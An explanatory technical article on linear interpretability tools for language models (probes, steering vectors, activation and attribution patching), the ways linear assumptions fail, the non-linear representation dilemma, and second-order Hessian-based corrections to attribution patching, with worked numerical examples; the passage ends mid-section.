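# Where linear approximations of neural network representations fail, and what second-order methods show

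## Linear tools for reading and changing a language model, and three ways linearity can fail

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and ends with a probability for each possible next word. Interpretability researchers study the intermediate lists to learn what the numbers represent and how they lead to the model's answers. Most of their tools are linear, meaning that they take weighted sums of the numbers, add a fixed list to them, or assume that doubling a change doubles its effect. These operations take little compute and often work, but they are approximations, because a language model as a whole is a nonlinear function. They can fail when the model represents a concept along a curve, when two properties of the text have a joint effect that neither has alone, or when a change has a disproportionate effect on the later parts of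 the network. Second-order methods, which track how quickly a slope changes, can measure some of these failures and correct some.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model. Each layer has an attention part, whose "heads" copy information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Each part computes a new vector and adds it to its input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

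The running total at a token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. After layer ℓ the total is

h(ℓ) = e + (the outputs of all attention and MLP parts up to layer ℓ)

where e is the token's initial vector. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

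An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer and one token position. It can be the whole residual stream there or something smaller, such as the output of a single attention head. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "this text is in French" or "this review is favourable".

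### Four linear tools

A linear probe is a classifier that reads a concept from an activation by a weighted sum and a threshold. With a for the activation, w for the weights and b for a constant,

score = w · a + b

and a score above zero means "concept present". The dot stands for multiplying each number in a by its weight and adding up the products. A lender who awards points for income, deducts points for debts and approves everybody above a cut-off makes the same calculation. To obtain the weights, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts, records the activations and fits w and b to the labels. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes of several designs to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models. The linear version simply averages the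 weighted sum over all the tokens of a prompt. Its attraction is the price. The model computes its activations anyway in the course of answering, so the probe adds only its own small sum, whereas a second language model of similar ability, reading along as a monitor, could double the bill.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to activations to change the model's behaviour:

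a′ = a + αv, with v = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation over texts that show the concept, μ₀ is the average over texts that lack it, and α is the steering strength. Each average can come from a single text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference while the model was writing, to make its text more positive. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) averaged over many pairs of examples, such as factual and hallucinated answers. Increasing α also changes things other than the target concept, so a fair comparison of two steering vectors has to hold these side effects constant.

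Activation patching answers a different sort of question, namely which part of the network matters for a given answer. The researcher replaces one activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, illustrates it with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which calls for "Mary". In a second prompt Mary gives the bag, and the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the second prompt, swaps in one activation from the first, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the output swings towards "Mary", the swapped activation held enough information about the giver to decide the answer. With M for the measured output (here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John"), a for the original activation and δ for the difference between the replacement and the original, the effect is

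Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the patched output typically falls somewhere between the outputs for the two prompts. Activation patching makes no linear assumption, because it runs the real network with the actual replacement activation. Researchers therefore use it as the exact test for checking methods that need less compute. It can still miss a head's normal role. If a later head compensates for a damaged one, patching the damaged head can show no effect even though it normally performs that function.

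The trouble is cost, because every patch needs its own run of the network. Attribution patching estimates all the patches together from a gradient. The gradient of M, written ∇M(a), lists for every number in the activation how fast M changes when that number alone rises a little. The estimate multiplies each slope by the distance to travel and adds up the results:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Attribution patching estimates how replacing an activation would change the model's output by assuming that the output keeps changing at its current rate, much as a driver travelling at 60 km/h expects to cover ten kilometres in the next ten minutes. The estimate is right if the rate holds. Two ordinary runs of the network and one backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients) are enough to estimate the effect for every activation in the model. Nanda estimates that testing every attention head at every position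 in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on a 100-token prompt takes about 30,000 times less computation this way than with exact patching. He recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and exact patching to confirm them.

### Why anyone expects linear tools to work

One reason to expect linear tools to work on transformers is that much of a transformer consists of addition. Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", and they show that the heads of an attention layer work in parallel, each adding its own contribution. The attribution-patching score of an attention layer is likewise the sum of its heads' scores, so a researcher can split the layer's estimated effect among its heads without running the model again. Nanda calls transformers "shockingly linear objects" and lists five main sources of nonlinearity: the softmax inside attention,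 the activation functions of the MLP neurons, the multiplication of attention weights by the value vectors, the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream, and the final softmax.

All but the last of these recur in layer after layer, so the nonlinearity adds up, and the small models that Elhage and colleagues analysed had no MLPs. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects that writing the stream as a sum of contributions does not help if the contributions themselves change. Even a network without residual connections can be written as such a sum. If a researcher adds a vector v at layer 10, the residual stream at layer 20 does not simply shift by v, because layers 11 to 20 receive different inputs, pass them through their activation functions and normalisation steps, and so add different outputs. The objection seems right that linearity is not guaranteed, but the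 note also raises the possibility that training with residual connections favours functions on which additive changes work fairly well. Whether additive changes do work has to be tested by experiment in each case.

### Encoding, readout and response

The claim that a concept "is linear" in a model can mean three different things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

A claim of linearity can be about encoding, readout or response. Linear encoding means that as the value t of a concept changes and everything else about the text stays the same, the activation moves along a straight line, a(t) = a₀ + t·d, for some starting point a₀ and direction d. Linear readout means that some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers the concept, so that w · a + b is close to t or, for a yes-or-no concept, falls on the right side of the threshold. Linear response means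 that the output M changes in proportion to the change δ in the activation, so that M(a + δ) − M(a) equals g · δ with the same slopes g however large δ is.

Two recent papers draw parts of this distinction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate the formation of a representation, which probes test, from its use by the rest of the network, which only interventions test. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide formation further into linear representation (encoding) and linear accessibility (readout). Different versions of the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the claim that networks encode features as directions in activation space, depend on different parts of this distinction. Some versions are looser than the straight-line test. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*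 (2024), defines linearity by whether features add together and grow by scaling, and allows a feature to occupy several dimensions.

Each of the three claims can fail while the other two hold, even in toy networks whose activation is just two numbers, x and y.

| Toy network | Activation (x, y) | Output M | Encoding straight? | Readout by weighted sum? | Response proportional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
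| Curved | (t, t²) | x + y | no | yes | yes |
| Crowded | p times (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1) | x + y | yes | no | yes |
| Bent output | (t, 2t) | x² | yes | yes | no |

In the curved network, let t be the number of stars in a film review. Reviews with one, two and three stars sit at (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), on a parabola. A probe with weights (1, 0) still returns the number of stars exactly, and the output is a plain sum. But steering in a straight line from a one-star to a three-star review leaves the parabola. The midpoint is (2, 5), which no review produces, since two-star reviews sit at (2, 4). How much harm this does depends on how the later layers respond to a second coordinate of 5 instead of 4.

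The crowded network has three features, cat, dog and horse, and only one occurs in any text. As the animal's prominence p increases, the activation moves in a straight line from zero, along (2, 0) for the cat, (0, 2) for the dog and (1, 1) for the horse. Each animal is encoded linearly, but a linear probe cannot single out the horse. If cats and dogs are to have no effect on the probe's score, both weights must be zero, and then horses have no effect either. Moving the threshold does not help, because at equal prominence the horse point lies midway between the other two, so its score is always their average and can never exceed both. A nonlinear rule ("both numbers are above zero") finds the horse every time. This is a small example of the gap between linear encoding and linear reading that Garg and colleagues analyse in networks that pack more features into an activation than it has dimensions.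 Lee and colleagues conclude that a failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing.

Even where readout works, the direction that reads a concept may differ from the direction that writes it. Garg and colleagues use the features "cat" and "happy" as an example; the numbers here are only for illustration. Suppose a cat adds (1, 0) to the activation and happiness adds (1, 1). The right probe for cats has weights (1, −1), which give 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy vector. But adding (1, −1) to an activation to put a cat into the text raises "cat" by two units and lowers "happy" by one, since (1, −1) is twice (1, 0) minus (1, 1). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes how, in general, a direction can predict a concept well by exploiting correlated variation without being the direction along which the model changes most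 effectively. The Fisher discriminant, a standard formula for probe weights, starts from the same difference of means as the steering vector but discounts directions in which texts of the same class vary a great deal. This helps tell classes apart, but there is no particular reason it should help move the model from one class to the other.

In the network with the bent output, the stars lie on a straight line and a probe reads them perfectly. Patching from one star to three raises the output from 1 to 9, a true effect of 8. The slope of x² at one star is 2 and x increases by 2, so attribution patching predicts an effect of 4. The error comes entirely from what the network does with the activation afterwards. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also locates the main error in real models in the downstream layers. In the curved network, the same patch has a true effect of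 10, and attribution patching predicts exactly 10 even though the stars lie on a parabola. The formula uses only the two endpoints and the slopes at one of them, so the arrangement of the concept's other values doesn't affect the prediction. A large attribution-patching error therefore shows that the response is nonlinear, but the size of the error doesn't show whether the representation is curved.

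The tools depend on different claims. A linear probe needs only readout. Attribution patching needs the response to be proportional over the distance of the patch. Steering with a fixed vector depends on encoding, because it assumes that one direction fits every text. It also needs a response that goes the right way, though not necessarily in proportion.

### The gradient, the Hessian and second-order estimates

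The driver who extrapolates from the speedometer can do better by noting the acceleration as well. For a function of many numbers the gradient plays the part of speed, and the part of acceleration falls to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each slope changes as each number in the activation moves. An estimate that includes both is a second-order approximation:

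M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The first term on the right is the attribution-patching estimate. To compute δᵀHδ in the second term, we multiply each pair of entries in δ together, multiply that product by the matching entry of the Hessian H, and add up the results. In the network with the bent output, the only nonzero entry of H is 2, so the second term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Adding this to the first-order estimate of 4 gives 8, the true effect.

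The Hessian also has entries for pairs of different numbers, which capture interactions, meaning the part of a joint effect beyond the sum of the separate effects. For example, if M = x × y and both x and y start at 0, raising either one alone to 1 leaves M at 0, but raising both makes it 1. Attribution patching is linear and has no term for the combination. Both slopes at the start are zero, so it predicts no effect, whereas the second-order term gives exactly 1. Nanda finds this "and" pattern in the John and Mary task, where certain heads must combine which name occurs twice with where each name stands in the sentence.

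The full Hessian of a real model is unwieldy, since an activation with 4,096 numbers has a Hessian with nearly 17 million entries. But the second-order term requires only the product of H and the vector δ, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP), which a second backward pass computes without building the matrix.

Second-order estimates are still local, like the gradient. Suppose M stays at zero until x reaches 2, then increases by 1 for each unit of x, roughly as many MLP neurons do. A patch from x = 1 to x = 3 has a true effect of 1. But the curve is flat at x = 1, so the slope and its rate of change are both zero, and the first- and second-order estimates are zero too. Nanda calls such flat regions saturated and thinks attribution patching is most likely to miss something important when a patch moves out of one. To detect the bend at x = 2, a method has to measure further along the path.

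## What theory says about linear and nonlinear encoding

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" covers claims of very different strength. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Much of this work cites the hypothesis as the reason for choosing a linear tool, without testing it. The mathematical support is weaker than these citations imply. But giving up linearity altogether creates another problem, because a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can find almost any structure in almost any network.

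### Strong, weak and causal versions

A 2022 Anthropic paper on toy models gave the standard wording of the idea that features are directions in activation space. Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that this wording could mean either that all the features a network uses are directions (the strong form) or that some are (the weak form).

A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and Lee and colleagues list several. In one, a small recurrent network repeats sequences of symbols, using a vector's direction to encode each symbol and its size to encode the symbol's place in the sequence. Another is the circle on which language models arrange the days of the week. Some would not count the circle, because Olah's looser definition lets one feature occupy several dimensions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat such findings as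 multi-dimensional linear features. They write that there is no known case of a pretrained large language model in which a variable with a causal role has a nonlinear representation.

The weak form, by contrast, is almost certainly true, but a defender can dismiss any counterexample as outside the "some" it covers. It also justifies very little, because we could know that the sentiment of film reviews has a direction without knowing whether deception has one.

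Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) made the hypothesis more precise by considering pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". In the subspace version, the difference between the two words' representations lies in the same subspace for every such pair. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept, and in the intervention version, adding a steering vector can change it. Their main theoretical result is that a suitable choice of coordinates unifies all three versions.

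### The inner product that unites probing and steering

At its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation h by an output vector u for each token, which gives the logits. For the prompt "He is the", the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · u(queen) − h · u(king) = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same number, which cancels. The difference between the two output vectors is therefore a ready-made linear probe for gender, and nobody has to train it.

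Like the cat probe in the previous section, this difference is not necessarily a good steering vector. Suppose that it is (−1, 2), and that the difference between the French word "roi" and the English "king" is (1, 1). Adding (−1, 2) to h raises the log-odds of the feminine word by 5, but also those of French by 1. Adding (−1, 1) instead raises the log-odds of the feminine word by 3 and leaves those of French unchanged. Park and colleagues require a steering vector to change its own concept, as (−1, 1) does, without affecting "causally separable" ones. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language can.

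The two vectors differ only because of the coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula. For any invertible matrix A and constant vector u₀, we can replace

u with A(u − u₀), and h with A⁻ᵀh

where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. This subtracts the same amount, h · u₀, from every logit, so all the probabilities stay as they were. We can now choose A so that the output differences for separable concepts become perpendicular. In the example, A can send the gender difference (−1, 2) to (1, 0) and the language difference (1, 1) to (0, 1). The steering vector (−1, 1) then becomes (3, 0), which points the same way as the gender probe. The dot product in these new coordinates is what Park and colleagues call the causal inner product.

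They found directions of this kind in LLaMA 2 7B for gender, translation, plurals and countries' capitals, but not for the part-whole relation. Directions for separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Lee and colleagues note, later work showed that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

The freedom to choose A also means that the angle between two features depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating or shearing the coordinates leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but only shearing changes angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Linear readability does not depend on the choice of coordinates, since a feature that a weighted sum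 can recover in one set of coordinates stays recoverable after any invertible linear change. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, if one model has such a linear property, so does every other model with the same output probabilities.

### Why the proofs stop at the last layer

The cancellation in the log-odds formula works because only one multiplication and a softmax separate h from the probabilities. Halfway through the network, many attention and MLP layers still follow, so the log-odds are not a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) traces the linear structure that training produces to the softmax, the cross-entropy training objective and the bias of the optimisation procedure. But it defines the model by the same final step, so Lee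 and colleagues restrict its guarantees to the last layer as well.

The theory predicts linearity in the last layer, but researchers mostly probe and steer in the middle layers. In experiments on sentiment, linear probes and steering worked best in middle layers and got worse towards the last. In a study of six traits, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, layer 15 of a 28-layer model was the most effective. Lee and colleagues collected nonlinear examples, which come most often from the last layer, and they call this mismatch with the theory an open problem.

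They do show, by simple algebra, that the three versions are consistent with each other at any layer. If a concept has a direction v, adding αv to an activation a raises its score a · v by α‖v‖². But this assumes the direction exists, and it concerns the probe's score rather than the model's output. The case for linear tools is still empirical at the layers where they are most useful.

### A claim about one model, layer, feature and dataset

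Lee and colleagues argue that the question "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not well defined. A claim of linearity needs to specify a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset, because changing any of these can reverse the result. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test (such as "man is to woman as king is to what?") but under 30% in a larger one. "Gender" means the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another. In the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map takes countries to their capitals but not companies to their chief executives, and this difference correlates with how often the two names occur together in the training text. Probes on a model of the board game Othello did much better when researchers labelled the stones "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

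Under the proposed definition, a feature is linearly represented if, for some weights W and constant b, Wa + b estimates the feature from the activations a with an average error below a stated tolerance over the stated dataset. The model uses this representation if a specified intervention on it produces the corresponding change in the output.

This makes the hypothesis refutable, but a linear probe's success on one dataset and layer doesn't justify using linear probes on others. The first part of the definition also tests readout rather than encoding, so the curved toy network of the previous section passes and the crowded one fails. Either crowding or curvature could therefore explain a linear probe's failure. How plausible crowding is depends on how many features a model can pack into one activation.

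### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues put bounds on the number of dimensions d that an activation needs if a decoder is to recover every feature's value to within a small error ε. They assume that encoding is perfectly linear, meaning that the activation is the sum of one vector per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. They also assume that at most k of the m features are active in any one text.

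If the decoder may be nonlinear, classical results on compressed sensing (the recovery of signals that are mostly zeros) show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. The decoder picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the activation.

A linear decoder uses one fixed probe vector for each feature. Every other active feature interferes by adding an error to the probe's score, in proportion to the overlap (the dot product) between the probe and that feature's vector. With k features active, these errors can add up, so each overlap has to stay below about ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Random directions achieve this once the dimension d is of the order of k² log(m)/ε², where m is the number of features.

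Cleverer arrangements can't do much better. In outline, the proof uses a table of the overlaps between all probes and all feature vectors. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to respond to its own feature, and its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and low rank must have a large entry somewhere off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply this to every sufficiently large subset of features, so each of these subsets contains an interfering pair. A classical theorem about graphs then shows that there are enough such pairs for some probe to suffer interference from 2k features. At least k of these push its score in the same direction, so the probe fails on a text that contains those k together.

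Here are the three formulas for a million features, with constant factors left out. Only comparisons along a row are meaningful.

| Decoder | Dimensions, up to a constant | 10 active features | 20 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | k log(m/k) | 115 | 216 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 | 1,445 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | 1,382 | 5,526 |

Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the number of dimensions required for nonlinear decoding and multiplies it by three or four for linear decoding. The total number of features matters much less. Going from a million to a billion raises the last formula by only half, so a layer can store exponentially more features than it has dimensions, even with linear decoding. Adding a constant and an activation function to the probe, as in an MLP neuron, doesn't change how fast the requirement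 grows. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer decoder could reduce it.

A nonlinear probe can therefore beat a linear one even when the encoding is perfectly linear, because many features are active at once. But the bounds apply to the best possible arrangement of features, and they don't show whether trained models come near it or how many features a typical paragraph activates. Crowding could therefore explain why a linear probe fails, but the bounds don't show that it is the most likely explanation.

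Linear probes can read features whose directions aren't perpendicular. Garg and colleagues construct an arrangement in which all the feature vectors point in almost the same direction and linear probes still separate them. This works because each probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' vectors. Linear readability guarantees that each feature has its own direction, at right angles to the others, only if all the feature and probe vectors have a length close to 1.

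### The non-linear representation dilemma

One way to recover information that linear methods might miss is to allow nonlinear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) shows what happens when those nonlinear methods are unrestricted.

The setting is causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Suppose a network is shown two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. The researcher guesses that the network first works out whether the left pair matches. To test this, she chooses an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to the guessed variable. She then does activation patching on those coordinates alone and maps the result back before the remaining layers run. The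 test succeeds if the network gives the answer the algorithm would give with this one variable swapped. The success rate is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The usual method allows only rotations and reflections as alignment maps, which assumes that the variable is represented linearly.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for the task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

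- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely have this property.
- At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to have room for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

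The proof builds the map directly. There are only countably many activations but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each activation a different number in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole activation. Copying a coordinate from a second input creates a combination that no ordinary input produces, and the map has to send this combination back to some activation. Any activation is allowed, so the construction works out what the algorithm would answer after the swap and picks an activation from which the network gives that answer. The third condition ensures that there are enough such activations. In effect, the map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so we learn nothing about how the network works from the perfect score.

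Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as alignment maps and found that many such maps can be learned in practice. On the task with two pairs, linear maps for a small three-layer network scored much worse in the third layer than in the first. A researcher could easily have taken this drop as evidence of where the network keeps its variables, but it disappeared with nonlinear maps. Even for an untrained network with random weights, the best nonlinear map scored over 80%.

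They obtained similar results with language models. The task resembles the John and Mary example, and the algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Of four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the larger two learned the task. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with all four models, and did so perfectly when the weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability at the task.

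Another experiment is the most informative because we know which algorithm the network was trained to use. The formula "(A and B) or (B and C)" is equivalent to "B and (A or C)", so two different algorithms give the same outputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a network specifically to use the first. With linear maps, the first algorithm got a perfect score and the second got about 75%. With nonlinear maps, the two scores were almost equal. When the researchers trained a network to use the second algorithm instead, both algorithms got a perfect score with nonlinear maps.

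Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that are encoded nonlinearly, but if they allow every map, they will find whatever algorithm they look for. There is no agreed rule for balancing a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers had the same argument about probes some years earlier, when they realized that a powerful probe can learn a task by itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. They proposed control tasks and measures of probe complexity, but did not settle the argument.

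### How far the dilemma goes

One candidate algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first object and leaves all the computation to the last step. The theorem covers this algorithm, but in practice its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The reversible network exceeded 99% on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, which looks like memorisation, but could not get above 55% on them when there were 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues accept that their proof describes "a form of extreme overfitting" and does not guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

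The choice of test data strongly affected how well the alignment results distinguished a trained network from an untrained one. In the main language-model experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, they could no longer find an alignment in the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. In the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps reasonably well.

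This doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the score of over 80% in the small untrained network also came from inputs that weren't used to train the map. Testing on new examples of the same kind is therefore not enough. Testing on new names also can't show which of two algorithms a trained network uses.

Geiger and Icard, who helped develop causal abstraction, accept the theorem, as does their co-author Harding. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement one. They answer that an algorithm can be implemented in this loose sense without explaining anything. A good explanation predicts what the system will do in new circumstances. If a child solves the two-pair puzzle with shapes and faces because she compares the two relations, she should also solve it with arrows.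 They also cite work in which variables found using only linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

Their appeal to prediction is persuasive, but they overstate how hard the troublesome maps are to find. They write that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn these maps. Such networks did fail for the algorithm that copies the first object, but they succeeded for most of the others. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the answer.

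### What a credible claim of nonlinear encoding needs

A claim that a model encodes a concept nonlinearly should first specify a small class of maps. "The weekdays lie on a circle" is a good claim because a plane, a centre and a radius provide few parameters for memorising the answers. "Some reversible network can find the weekday" is weaker because such a network could be flexible enough to memorise them. A quick check is to fit the same class of maps to a copy of the model with random weights. If the score is just as high there, it is not evidence of anything the model learned.

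The test data should be held out and should also differ in kind from the fitting data, with new names, topics or phrasings as well as new sentences. For a concept like deception, this could mean fitting the map on one type of lie and testing it on another.

The claim also needs a causal test, since a nonlinear probe may succeed only because a linear encoding is crowded, or may read information that the model never uses. Interventions are most informative when the linear and nonlinear accounts predict different outputs. If the weekdays lie on a circle that later layers use, moving an activation along the arc from Monday to Wednesday should pass through Tuesday, and moving it in a straight line should do so less reliably. The other two requirements still apply, because every misleading score that Sutter and colleagues reported came from an intervention.

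## How the error of attribution patching is derived and corrected

Researchers who want to search a whole model usually start with attribution patching and accept some error. Zhang and Wang use Taylor's theorem to split this error into a second-order term, which researchers can compute without making the patch, and a remainder, which they can only bound. Researchers can use the second-order term to identify unreliable estimates or to correct them. It is less clear whether the term is worth computing, because patching a single component exactly takes less work.

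### The error along the path of a patch

Suppose a researcher makes a patch gradually, moving the activation in a straight line from a to a + δ. A fraction t of the way along, the output is f(t) = M(a + tδ), which is an ordinary function of one number. Its slope at the start, f′(0), is ∇M(a) · δ, the attribution-patching estimate Δ̂. Its second derivative f″(t) is δᵀH(a + tδ)δ, where H is the Hessian at that point of the path. Taylor's theorem gives the true effect Δ as

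Δ = f(1) − f(0) = f′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) f″(t) dt

The factor 1 − t is there because a change of slope early in the path affects everything after it, while a change near the end hardly matters. If the curvature stayed at its starting value, the integral would be half of f″(0). So we can write

Δ = Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

where H is now the Hessian at the starting point and the remainder Φ collects the effect of changes in curvature along the way. To bound Φ, Zhang and Wang assume that the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance from the start. The curvature f″(t) then differs from f″(0) by at most L₃t‖δ‖³, and since the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6,

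|Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ / 6

Halving a patch therefore halves the first-order estimate, quarters the second-order term and divides the bound on the remainder by eight. This fits Nanda's finding that attribution patching worked decently in practice for small activations, such as the output of one head, but badly for the whole residual stream.

If the remainder is small, the sign of the second-order term gives the direction of the error. Attribution patching underestimates the change if the output curves upwards along the path, and overestimates it if the output curves downwards. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) contains a real example of overestimation. As the patch progressed on one connection between two components, the output rose more and more slowly, so the estimate based on the initial slope was larger than the actual rise.

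Nobody knows L₃ in advance for a real network, so Zhang and Wang estimated it by measuring the Hessian's effect at three points on each path. The resulting bound held for 82% of the pairs of attention head and prompt in GPT-2 and for 95% in Gemma-2-2B. A true upper bound would always hold, so three points must sometimes be too few to find the sharpest change in curvature.

### Whose curvature it is

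H describes everything between the patched activation and the output. For a single MLP neuron with input z and output u = g(z), the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M″(u) · g′(z)² + M′(u) · g″(z)

The first term comes from the curvature of the later layers. The second comes from the curvature of the neuron's activation function g, scaled by how strongly the later layers respond to the neuron. Zhang and Wang tried correcting the estimates with only ½g″(z)δ², but the errors were above 750%, larger than without the correction. They conclude that curvature at the component is of little use.

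Their conclusion seems too strong. The formula they tried omits the factor M′(u), which converts a change in the neuron into a change in the output, so the formula would fail even if the curvature of the neuron's activation function were the only source of error. Their other measurements suggest that this curvature matters a good deal. In Pythia-410M, the median error was about 35% for patches made before the activation function and 4% for patches made after it. They are right, though, that a complete correction needs the curvature of the whole remaining network.

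### Two backward passes instead of a matrix

A second backward pass can compute the Hessian-vector product Hδ because, as Barak Pearlmutter pointed out in 1994, this product is itself a gradient:

Hδ = ∇(∇M(a) · δ), with δ held fixed

An example is M = x²y at the point (1, 2), with a patch δ = (1, 1) that raises both x and y by 1. A first backward pass computes the slopes (2xy, x²) = (4, 1), so the attribution-patching estimate of the change in M is 5. The program must record how it computed these slopes so that it can differentiate them. The dot product of the slopes with δ is 2xy + x². A second backward pass computes the gradient of this dot product, (2y + 2x, 2x) = (6, 2), which is Hδ. The dot product of Hδ with δ is 8, and half of this is the second-order correction, 4. The second-order estimate is therefore 5 + 4 = 9. The actual change in M is 10, from 2 to 12, so the remainder is 1.

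In a benchmark from ICLR Blogposts, which differentiated with respect to a network's weights, a Hessian-vector product usually took two to four times as long as a gradient and used two to three times as much memory. With one PyTorch interface, it took four to five times as long for some transformers. Zhang and Wang measured a ratio of 2.8 to 2.9 between their correction and plain attribution patching.

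### A worked example

The logistic function, M(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is the probability that the softmax gives the first of two options, where a is the first option's logit minus the second's. Its slope is M(1 − M), and its second derivative is M(1 − M)(1 − 2M).

Suppose patching changes a from −2 to 0. The output then rises from 0.119 to 0.5, a true change of 0.381. The slope at −2 is 0.105, so attribution patching predicts 2 × 0.105 = 0.210, little more than half of the true change. The second derivative there is 0.080, so the second-order term adds ½ × 2² × 0.080 = 0.160. This brings the estimate to 0.370 and leaves an error of 0.011. The smallest L₃ that satisfies the assumption on this path is 0.040, which gives a bound of 0.053, about five times the remaining error. The bounds for real networks are similarly loose, with a median ratio of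 bound to remaining error of 3.4 in GPT-2 and 7.6 in Gemma-2-2B.

The reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

Here the score is 0.160/0.210 = 0.76, so the predicted error is 76% of the estimate. The actual error is 81%. A score near 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. The score divides by the estimate because the true effect is unknown when the score is needed. Zhang and Wang prove that the relative error lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R, where α is the bound on the remainder divided by the size of the second-order term. The guarantee is useful only if α is well below 1, and checking this requires L₃ again.

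For patches that are too long for one correction, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps. At the start of each step the algorithm computes the gradient and a Hessian-vector product afresh, estimates the change over that step to second order, and adds it to a running total. Each step is K times shorter, so its remainder is bounded by 1/K³ of the original bound. There are K steps, and the bound on the total error falls as 1/K²:

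|error| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ / (6K²)

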